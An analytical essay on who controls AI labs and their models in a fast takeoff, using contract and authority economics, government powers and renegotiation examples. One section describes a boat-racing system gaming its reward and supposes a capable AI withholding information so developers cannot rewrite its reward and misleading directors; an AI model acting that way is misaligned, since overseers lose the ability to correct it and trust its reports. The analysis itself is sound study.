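A director can have an undisputed right to decide and still do whatever the staff recommend. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. The person with the relevant information often has real authority without formal authority.

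In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until someone studies them. At least one would be disastrous, so nobody chooses at random. In an AI lab, the superior is the board and the subordinate is the staff. If the board learns enough to compare the projects, it picks its own favourite. If only the staff learn enough, they recommend their favourite, and the board approves it because it expects that project to be better than none. If neither side learns enough, no project goes ahead.

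Suppose the board's favourite is worth 100 to it and the staff's favourite is worth a fraction α of that. The board learns enough with probability E and the staff with probability *e*. The expected value to the board, before the cost of its own study, is

100E + 100α(1 − E)*e*

The staff also decide how hard to study. If getting their favourite is worth 1 to them and studying with effort *e* lowers their payoff by *e*²/2, they choose *e* = 1 − E. They therefore study less when the board is more likely to overrule them.

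| Board learns enough (E) | Board chooses | Staff choose in effect | No project | Value to board if α = 0.6 | Value to board if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| 20% | 20% | 64% | 16% | 58.4 | 32.8 |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 59.2 | 23.1 |

The numbers are illustrative. In the last row the board has lost almost all its real authority, although its formal authority is the same as in the first. If the staff want much the same thing as the board, the board loses little of the value, because the staff study harder when they expect to get their way. If their aims differ, the board loses more than half the value.

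Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including overload, urgent decisions and having more than one superior. A takeoff would create the first two, since directors would face more decisions and have less time for each. Anthropic already has the third, because its managers answer to a board whose members are chosen by two different bodies. Managers who know more than either group of directors could win one group's support for a plan the other would reject.

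In a related argument, Weiss says that outsiders whom a lab appoints to protect the public may decide badly even if they have no conflict of interest, because they know less than the founders do. Investors and suppliers can also press them by withholding money or computing power, and even a director who cares only about the public may give in to keep the company from failing.

In practice, Anthropic's trustees and the members of its board's safety and risk committee know how large institutions fail, but none of them could be expected to tell from a training log whether a model was ready to design its successor. The four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". The committee consisted of the chief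 executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

Directors can become better informed without learning to train models themselves. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to embed outside evaluators in the company. In the model, such evaluators would raise E if they reported to the directors and managers did not decide what the evaluators saw. But staff who expect the board to check everything have less reason to investigate on their own. In the example, with α at 0.6, raising E from 20 to 50 percent adds 6.6 to the board's value, compared with 15.6 if staff kept investigating as hard as before.

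The board can also refuse a recommendation it does not understand. In the model, refusing is safe and has a value of zero. In a takeoff, refusing might be the safest choice, or it might let a less careful rival get ahead, and a board that cannot evaluate the project may not be able to tell which.

### Instructions to an AI as an incomplete contract

The staff may come to depend on AI as the board depends on them. Suppose the staff independently understand one in five of an AI's recommendations, and the directors understand one in five of the proposals they receive. If which ones the directors understand is unrelated to which ones the staff understand, 64 percent of the recommendations would pass through both levels without anyone understanding them. The AI would then have much of the real authority over the company that owns it.

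Whether this matters depends on how well the AI's choices match what its owner wants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's instructions to an incomplete contract. In reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to collect points by circling around the targets without finishing the race. The reward matched what the developers wanted in the situations they had thought of, but not in that one.

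Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that most of the reasons contracts are incomplete have parallels in reward design. For example, some things people value are too hard to express in a form that a system can learn. Developers may also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to revise the reward once they know more. Misspecified rewards are therefore routine and largely unavoidable.

Commercial contracts work despite their gaps partly because law and custom fill them. A farmer may promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday without mentioning hurricanes, but both sides understand that a hurricane that destroys the crop changes what the farmer owes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that uses such shared expectations to fill gaps in its instructions, as people do. Today's language models do this far better than the boat-racing system did, since they have learned from human writing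 what people usually mean. This learning helps least in situations nobody has faced before, for which there may be no custom to learn.

Two companies that find a gap in their contract can stop and negotiate, but an AI that finds a gap in its instructions during a task will often fill it and continue. Its owner has the right to reverse the decision, but has to discover it first. A system running thousands of experiments could make many such decisions before anyone reviewed one.

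Developers choose an AI's goal, which employers can't do for their employees, but a conflict can still arise if the AI learns a different goal from the one intended. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if it merely maximizes its own reward at the expense of what people want. A more capable system might predict that its developers were about to rewrite its reward, and withhold information to prevent them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α (how closely the two sides' interests align) would be low, and the AI would also be keeping E (the chance that the principal is informed) low. If directors asked that system whether its instructions needed changing, it would have more reason than anyone else to mislead them.

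### When the state decides

An owner decides how an asset is used only where neither law nor contract already settles the matter. Some laws let a government forbid a use of an asset, others let it order the owner to use the asset in a certain way, and a few let it take the asset. These powers affect control of a lab's weights in very different ways.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Anthropic still owned the weights during the withdrawal, and the order gave the government no right to run them, but officials rather than Anthropic's board decided whether customers could use the models.

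An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. A lab that has seen a rival's models withdrawn has good reason to ask permission even when no law requires it.

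A lab that is banned from releasing a model may still be able to use it for its own research. Export controls can sometimes restrict access within a company, because US rules generally treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. A lab with many foreign researchers might have to deny some of them access to its best model.

As a customer, the government can also pressure a lab. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The two were in effect bargaining over residual control, because the Pentagon's wording would have let it decide on every lawful use the contract did not mention.

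When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. A ban that broad would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of Anthropic's compute. Anthropic argued that the law applied only to contractors' use of its models in military work, and sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute while it considered the case.

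The designation threatened what Anthropic could fall back on if negotiations failed. It did not prohibit Anthropic from using its weights or give the Pentagon a copy. But a company that might lose its chip suppliers as well as one customer has much more to fear from a failed negotiation, whatever rights it has over its own models.

### Could the government direct or seize a lab's assets?

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence. Its main power lets the government require a company to accept its orders and fill them before anyone else's. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so whether the government could use them in a takeoff would depend partly on when the takeoff happened.

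Computing time is a standard service, so the Act applies to it fairly easily. The government could order a cloud company to run military work ahead of a lab's. The Act also protects companies from paying damages for harm caused by obeying such an order. A lab that lost computing time this way might therefore have no claim against the cloud company, even if its contract would otherwise entitle it to compensation.

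It is less clear whether the government could use the Act to obtain a model without its usual restrictions. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if it does not supply the item or if the customer will not meet its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that a model without safeguards is a different product, and that its usage policy is one of its regular terms. The government could reply that it wants the same weights with fewer conditions. The Act's drafters had in mind goods such as steel and machine parts, which work the same way whether or not the seller approves of how the buyer will use them.

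The Defense Production Act does not let the government seize a lab. Its original power to requisition property ended in 1953. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman needed authority from Congress to take over steel mills to prevent a wartime strike. A president who wanted to take a lab's weights or data centres would need another statute, and the Constitution would require the government to pay just compensation.

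Seizing a data centre deprives its owner of the chips, but a government could copy a lab's weights and leave the lab with its own copy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution and that the power to exclude others is central to owning them. The government could therefore owe the lab compensation for ending that exclusivity, even if the lab's copy worked just as well. A court would have to put a price on the weights, and compensation years later would not restore the lab's control over their use.

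Researchers are harder to commandeer than weights or compute. The Defense Production Act's power over priorities expressly excludes employment contracts. The government could order a lab to run its model, but it could not use that power to make the lab's researchers stay and train the next one.

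## What changes when AI advances faster than contracts can be renegotiated?

In the original theory, the power plant always gets low-ash coal if the switch is worth the cost, so ownership of the mine affects only how the two sides split the money and what they invested beforehand. But if talks fail or take too long, the plant burns high-ash coal, and ownership then determines what happens to the asset as well as who profits from it. Hart accepts this for models in which bargaining can fail, because the parties may use the fallbacks that ownership gives them even when both would gain from a deal.

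Renegotiation goes smoothly in the theory because both sides see the same facts and have enough money to pay each other. They also need time to reach a deal before someone has to act, and they must be able to rely on each other's promises. A takeoff could undermine all four conditions.

### How far AI could advance during a notice period

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans, doubles about every 3.6 months. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

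| Period | Growth if length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, the notice period in Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX | 1.8-fold | 8-fold |
| Six months, the time between OpenAI and Microsoft's last two agreements | 3.2-fold | 64-fold |
| One year | 10-fold | 4,000-fold |

The last column is hypothetical. At the present rate, a lab's models could do tasks nearly twice as long by the end of a 90-day notice period as at the start. That is fast, but OpenAI and Microsoft still agreed on new terms after six months of such growth. If the length doubled every month, the models could do tasks about eight times as long by the time the notice expired, and the lab would be bargaining over something very different.

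The growth rate is more certain than the estimated task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. With a 10 percent change in either direction, growth over 90 days would be between about 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

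A longer task length does not translate directly into more useful AI, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mostly covers tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can score. The people who set the benchmark times were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so an experienced employee would often be faster. AI also does worse on messier work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics.

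*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. One projection for September 2026 is 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own work. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projection between June and October. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, as Naam discusses, but the gap is a reason to doubt that work inside labs is changing as fast as the benchmark.

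Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI, even an accurate one, has units of equal size like degrees Celsius. A model that can complete tasks three times as long is therefore not necessarily three times as capable. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes closer to measuring research speed. People tried to make a training program run faster with the help of one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up on one task. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind the growth in its researchers' code and experiments because other bottlenecks remain.

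What matters for a contract is how much the value of the weights and chips changes, which none of these studies measures. A model could gain far more value from a small improvement that supplies the last skill needed to automate a job than from a large improvement in a skill nobody pays for.

### When the two sides expect different futures

OpenAI and Microsoft took at least four weeks to get from a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 to a binding agreement in October. Companies can move faster in a crisis, as OpenAI's board and staff did in November 2023, but that dispute was mainly about one decision. A takeoff could require many decisions at once.

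Talks can also stall because one side expects its position to improve. Suppose an agreement today would give a lab and its partner 100 to divide, and waiting three months would reduce this to 90. Each would get 20 without an agreement today. The partner is building its own model and expects its fallback to reach 60 by then. If they split the gain from agreement equally, it expects to receive 65 by waiting:

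60 + ½(90 − 60 − 20) = 65

The lab thinks the partner's model will disappoint and both fallbacks will stay at 20, so it expects to get 45 by waiting. Together they want at least 110 to settle today, but there is only 100 to divide, so they wait and lose 10, even though each is acting sensibly given its beliefs. If they agreed about the partner's prospects, whether good or bad, they could find a price today.

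Such disagreements are likely because even specialists find AI progress hard to predict. On 14 January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the leading model at the end of the year would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. The best result measured by then was about five hours. A model released soon afterwards reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By 5 March Cotra considered the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A company that relied on similar forecasts in an annual contract could have wanted to renegotiate within two months.

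### What a lab can safely reveal

Equal information is also unlikely in a takeoff, because the lab would probably know much more than its partner about its latest model.

Suppose a lab wants extra chips that are worth 30 to their owner. They are worth 100 to the lab if its new method works and 40 if it does not. The lab knows which, while the owner thinks the two are equally likely. If the owner asks for 100, it expects 65, because half the time it gets 100 and half the time it keeps chips worth 30. If it asks for 40, it is sure to sell but gets only 40, so it asks for 100. If the method has failed, the chips then stay with the owner even though they are worth more to the lab.

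A lab whose method has failed could show its results to the owner of the chips it uses to get a lower price. But an owner that builds its own models could learn from them. When Anthropic redacted the evidence in METR's October assessment of its research, it said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Several of Anthropic's chip suppliers also develop AI.

An independent evaluator could review the evidence and share only its conclusion with the owner. METR published its main conclusions about risk despite the redactions. A conclusion may still be too imprecise to set a price, since METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. Shared uncertainty is less of an obstacle than secrecy, because two equally unsure companies can bargain over an average.

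Economists have designed other procedures for bargaining with private information. Hart notes that these can work if both sides had the same information when they signed the original contract, but that nobody seems to use them.

### Money now and promises later

A lab may also be unable to pay for a decision that would benefit both sides. Hart gives the example of a firm that owes a lender 80 but has only 40. The firm's assets would earn 100 in the next period if left in place, but the lender could seize them now and sell them for 60. To persuade the lender to wait, the firm would have to promise it part of the 100. In the model, the manager can pocket those earnings, and the assets will be worthless afterwards, so the lender couldn't enforce the promise by threatening to seize them. The lender therefore sells the assets now, and 40 of value is lost.

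A manager repays a loan because missing a payment would mean losing the assets, and this threat stops working only at the end of the loan. A takeoff could bring a lab and its partner to that point sooner. Once a lab has trained a successor model and copied it to someone else's chips, the lab may no longer need the partner whose chips or permission made the training possible.

A lab with audited accounts cannot hide its earnings as easily as the manager in the model, so it can offer shares in place of cash. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, for example, gives it a claim on OpenAI's future success. But the value of a shareholder's claim depends on the rights attached to the shares and the courts that enforce them. A lab might spend all its revenue on chips and pay no dividends for years without breaking any promise.

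Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) examines what happens when no court can enforce a promise. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome whatever rights they start with. If it applied to politics, a ruler who was blocking economic growth to stay in power could allow it in exchange for a share of the gains. Acemoglu argues that such deals fail because no outside party can enforce them. Citizens could offer the ruler a pension to step down, but he could not make them pay once he had lost power. If he stayed in power, he could break a promise to tax them lightly.

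Acemoglu's argument applies most directly to a government that asks for a copy of a lab's weights and promises to use it for only one purpose. American courts can restrain the government, as a judge did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but the lab may never learn of a broken promise if the use is secret.

Courts can normally enforce contracts between two companies, so the argument applies to them only in part. Suppose a lab needs its partner's consent to train a successor. If the partner refuses, each company ends up with 100. If it consents, the lab ends up with 1,000, minus whatever it pays the partner, and the partner gets only that payment. Any payment between 100 and 900 would leave both better off. The lab has only 50 in cash, so it offers that now and promises 200 later. The partner should consent only if it thinks the lab is at least 25% likely to pay the 200.

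The chance would normally be much higher than that, because the partner could sue. That chance would fall if the successor made the lab rich enough to fight the case for years, or if the lab could move its assets beyond the court's reach. Even if a court eventually enforced the payment, it could not restore the partner's earlier power over the lab. The partner might therefore ask for payment in stages and consent to one training run at a time, so that it always had something to withhold. In a fast takeoff, however, a single run might make its consent unnecessary.

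### The cost of feeling cheated

Hart and Moore's *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008) starts from the idea that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. No contract can specify perfect cooperation, so someone who feels cheated can do a worse job without breaching it. Hart and Moore call this shading. A supplier might deliver slightly worse goods, and a buyer might withhold information that would make the supplier's work easier.

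In a simplified version, Hart describes a buyer who values a product at 20. The product will cost the seller 10 to make, or 16 in bad conditions, and a court cannot verify which. The buyer can offer a fixed price of 10, but the seller will then refuse to trade in bad conditions. Or the buyer can offer a flexible contract that lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16 later.

Under the flexible contract, the buyer pays 16 in bad conditions and 10 otherwise. But when the buyer pays 10, the seller feels entitled to 16 and is aggrieved by 6. Suppose shading then costs the buyer half that amount, or 3. If bad conditions have probability *p*, the buyer's expected gains are:

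Fixed price: 10(1 − *p*)

Flexible price: 7(1 − *p*) + 4*p*

The fixed price is better if *p* is below about 43 percent. It sometimes prevents a worthwhile trade, but otherwise it gives the two sides nothing to argue about. The example assumes that the seller has no money. A seller with money could pay the buyer in advance for a fixed price of 16, and the two sides could then always trade without ill feeling.

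Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested this trade-off on students. Many sellers shaded under flexible contracts but few did under fixed ones, and buyers often chose fixed contracts and earned more from them. Shading cost the seller a little and the buyer a lot, so if sellers had cared only about money, they would never have shaded and buyers would always have chosen flexible contracts. In a later experiment, letting buyers and sellers renegotiate a fixed contract when costs were high made fixed contracts even more attractive, although some shading followed.

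A takeoff makes it harder to choose between fixed and flexible contract terms because it makes large changes likely. A five-year lease at a fixed rent avoids arguments while the market is calm, but a lab and its compute supplier that expect upheaval need flexible terms, which create more occasions for resentment. Research by Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart suggests that people also judge the fairness of a new contract by their previous one. This helps them if little has changed, but if conditions have changed a lot, they may fail to agree on a new contract even though both would gain.

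Shading would do the most harm where a lab depends on daily help, since a supplier's engineers could, for instance, respond slowly to faults in a large cluster without clearly breaking the contract. It would harm a partner less if that partner already has a working copy of the weights and needs nothing more from the lab. Automation could also reduce shading, because an AI system running a data centre need not resent its owner's rivals, although the owner could still tell it to give them poor service.

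The experiments involved students and modest sums. Directors with billions of dollars at stake may be less willing to pay for revenge, and their lawyers may insist on a deal. The evidence for shading is therefore stronger for the people who carry out an agreement than for the boards that sign it.

### Could AI write fuller contracts and renegotiate them faster?

AI may also make contracts better. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) starts from a remark by Sam Altman, who imagined AI agents that negotiate with one another and consult people only when they need guidance. Language models can already draft clauses cheaply, including clauses for unlikely events that a human lawyer would not spend time on.

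Rinehart relies on *Contractibility Design*, a paper by the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, which separates two costs of making a contract precise. Front-end costs come from foreseeing events and writing rules for them. Back-end costs come from proving afterwards that someone broke a rule. *Contractibility Design* finds that front-end costs leave contracts incomplete, whereas back-end costs do not. If a contract has ten levels of performance and the parties add an eleventh, they may have to distinguish it in advance from each of the other ten, but the new level matters only in the few cases that fall between two existing levels. Back-end costs arise only for events that happen, so they stay more in line with the benefit of precision.

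If AI cuts front-end costs, contracts should therefore cover more. But Corrao, Flynn and Sastry find that even very small front-end costs make some vagueness worthwhile, which implies that gaps will remain. Rinehart doubts that courts will accept an AI system's logs or explanations as proof of a breach. Rinehart is also concerned about state laws against practising law without a licence, though these are probably a minor problem for a large lab, whose own lawyers can approve what the AI writes.

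Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect contracts to remain incomplete even if machines make every decision, because the machines multiply the situations a contract would have to cover. They call this a "red queen" scenario, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in place. Twenty relevant yes-or-no facts produce about a million combinations, and 30 produce about a billion. Most combinations need no rule of their own, but a drafter still has to work out which ones do. An AI drafter also cannot describe a research method that nobody has discovered yet.

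AI could also make renegotiation faster. AI agents acting for each side could exchange thousands of offers in an hour and find trades that executives would miss. They might also help when each side has information it wants to keep from the other. A lab and its partner could give their confidential information to a jointly chosen AI system, which would propose a price and then delete the information, provided both sides could verify the deletion.

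Faster negotiation alone would not give a lab money it lacked or make its promises more credible. People would also still have to make some decisions. Boards approve large deals, and OpenAI may need two state attorneys general to accept changes to its structure. If directors let AI agents sign for them, they would save time but lose the chance to reject a bad deal.

An AI lab's partner would also face an unusual conflict of interest, because the best negotiating agent available to it might run on the lab's own model. The partner would have to trust that the lab had not trained the model to favour the lab. The lab might also keep a better model for itself. The two sides would then reach agreements sooner, but the terms would reflect the difference between their agents.

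Some changes need no renegotiation. For example, a lease can tie rent to the market price of similar chips, so that a shortage raises the rent automatically. This works for prices that both sides can observe, but it would not settle whether a licence for "internal use" lets a partner train a rival model.

### One dispute at two speeds

Suppose a partner holds a copy of a lab's model in its own data centre and starts using it to train a successor. The lab objects, and both companies expect a court to side with the lab eventually. Over the model's remaining useful life, this use would be worth 100 to the partner and would cost the lab 140 in lost business. Because of a damages cap, the lab can recover almost nothing for the period before the court acts.

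This example assumes that the model loses half its remaining value each time AI capability doubles, because newer models replace it. Capability doubles every 3.6 months in a slow takeoff, as METR's task lengths do now, and every month in a fast one. After *t* months, the partner has used 1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*) of the model's original value, where *d* is the doubling time in months. These assumptions are illustrative, since nobody has measured how quickly a model's value falls in a takeoff.

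The lab can pay the partner to stop immediately. If the partner would otherwise use a share *s* of the value before a court stopped it, the partner would gain 100*s* and the lab would lose 140*s*. Splitting the difference gives a payment of 120*s*.

| When an order would stop the partner | Value used, slow takeoff | Payment to stop now, slow takeoff | Value used, fast takeoff | Payment to stop now, fast takeoff |
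|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two weeks | 9% | 11 | 29% | 35 |
| After three months | 44% | 53 | 88% | 105 |
| After two years | 99% | 119 | Almost 100% | 120 |

The lab has the same legal rights in every row. Those rights are worth a good deal if a judge can act within two weeks, especially in a slow takeoff, but almost nothing at either speed if the lab has to wait two years for a full trial. In the fast takeoff, the partner's possession of the model matters more than the lab's ownership of it if a court order takes longer than a month, because by then the partner has used half the value.

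Talks would help only if they ended well before the court order. In a fast takeoff, two weeks of bargaining would use up 29 percent of the value at stake. Damages could help more, because a partner that expected to repay the lab's entire loss would stop without being paid to, however slow the court was. But a judge would have to estimate what the lab had lost during a period unlike any before it.

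Possession can favour the lab instead. Suppose the lab has the only copy of a new model and the partner claims its licence covers the model. If a court takes three months to order the lab to hand it over, the partner receives a model worth 56 percent of its original value in a slow takeoff and about 12 percent in a fast one.

The companies could agree in advance on what each may do during a dispute, and appoint someone to decide quickly. The International Chamber of Commerce's arbitration rules normally give an emergency arbitrator 15 days to make an order, though a party may still need a court to enforce it. In a fast takeoff, the choice of interim rule could matter more than the final judgment. If the partner must stop whenever the lab objects, the lab can block legitimate uses by raising weak objections, but if the partner may continue until it loses the dispute, it can use up most of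 the model's value first.
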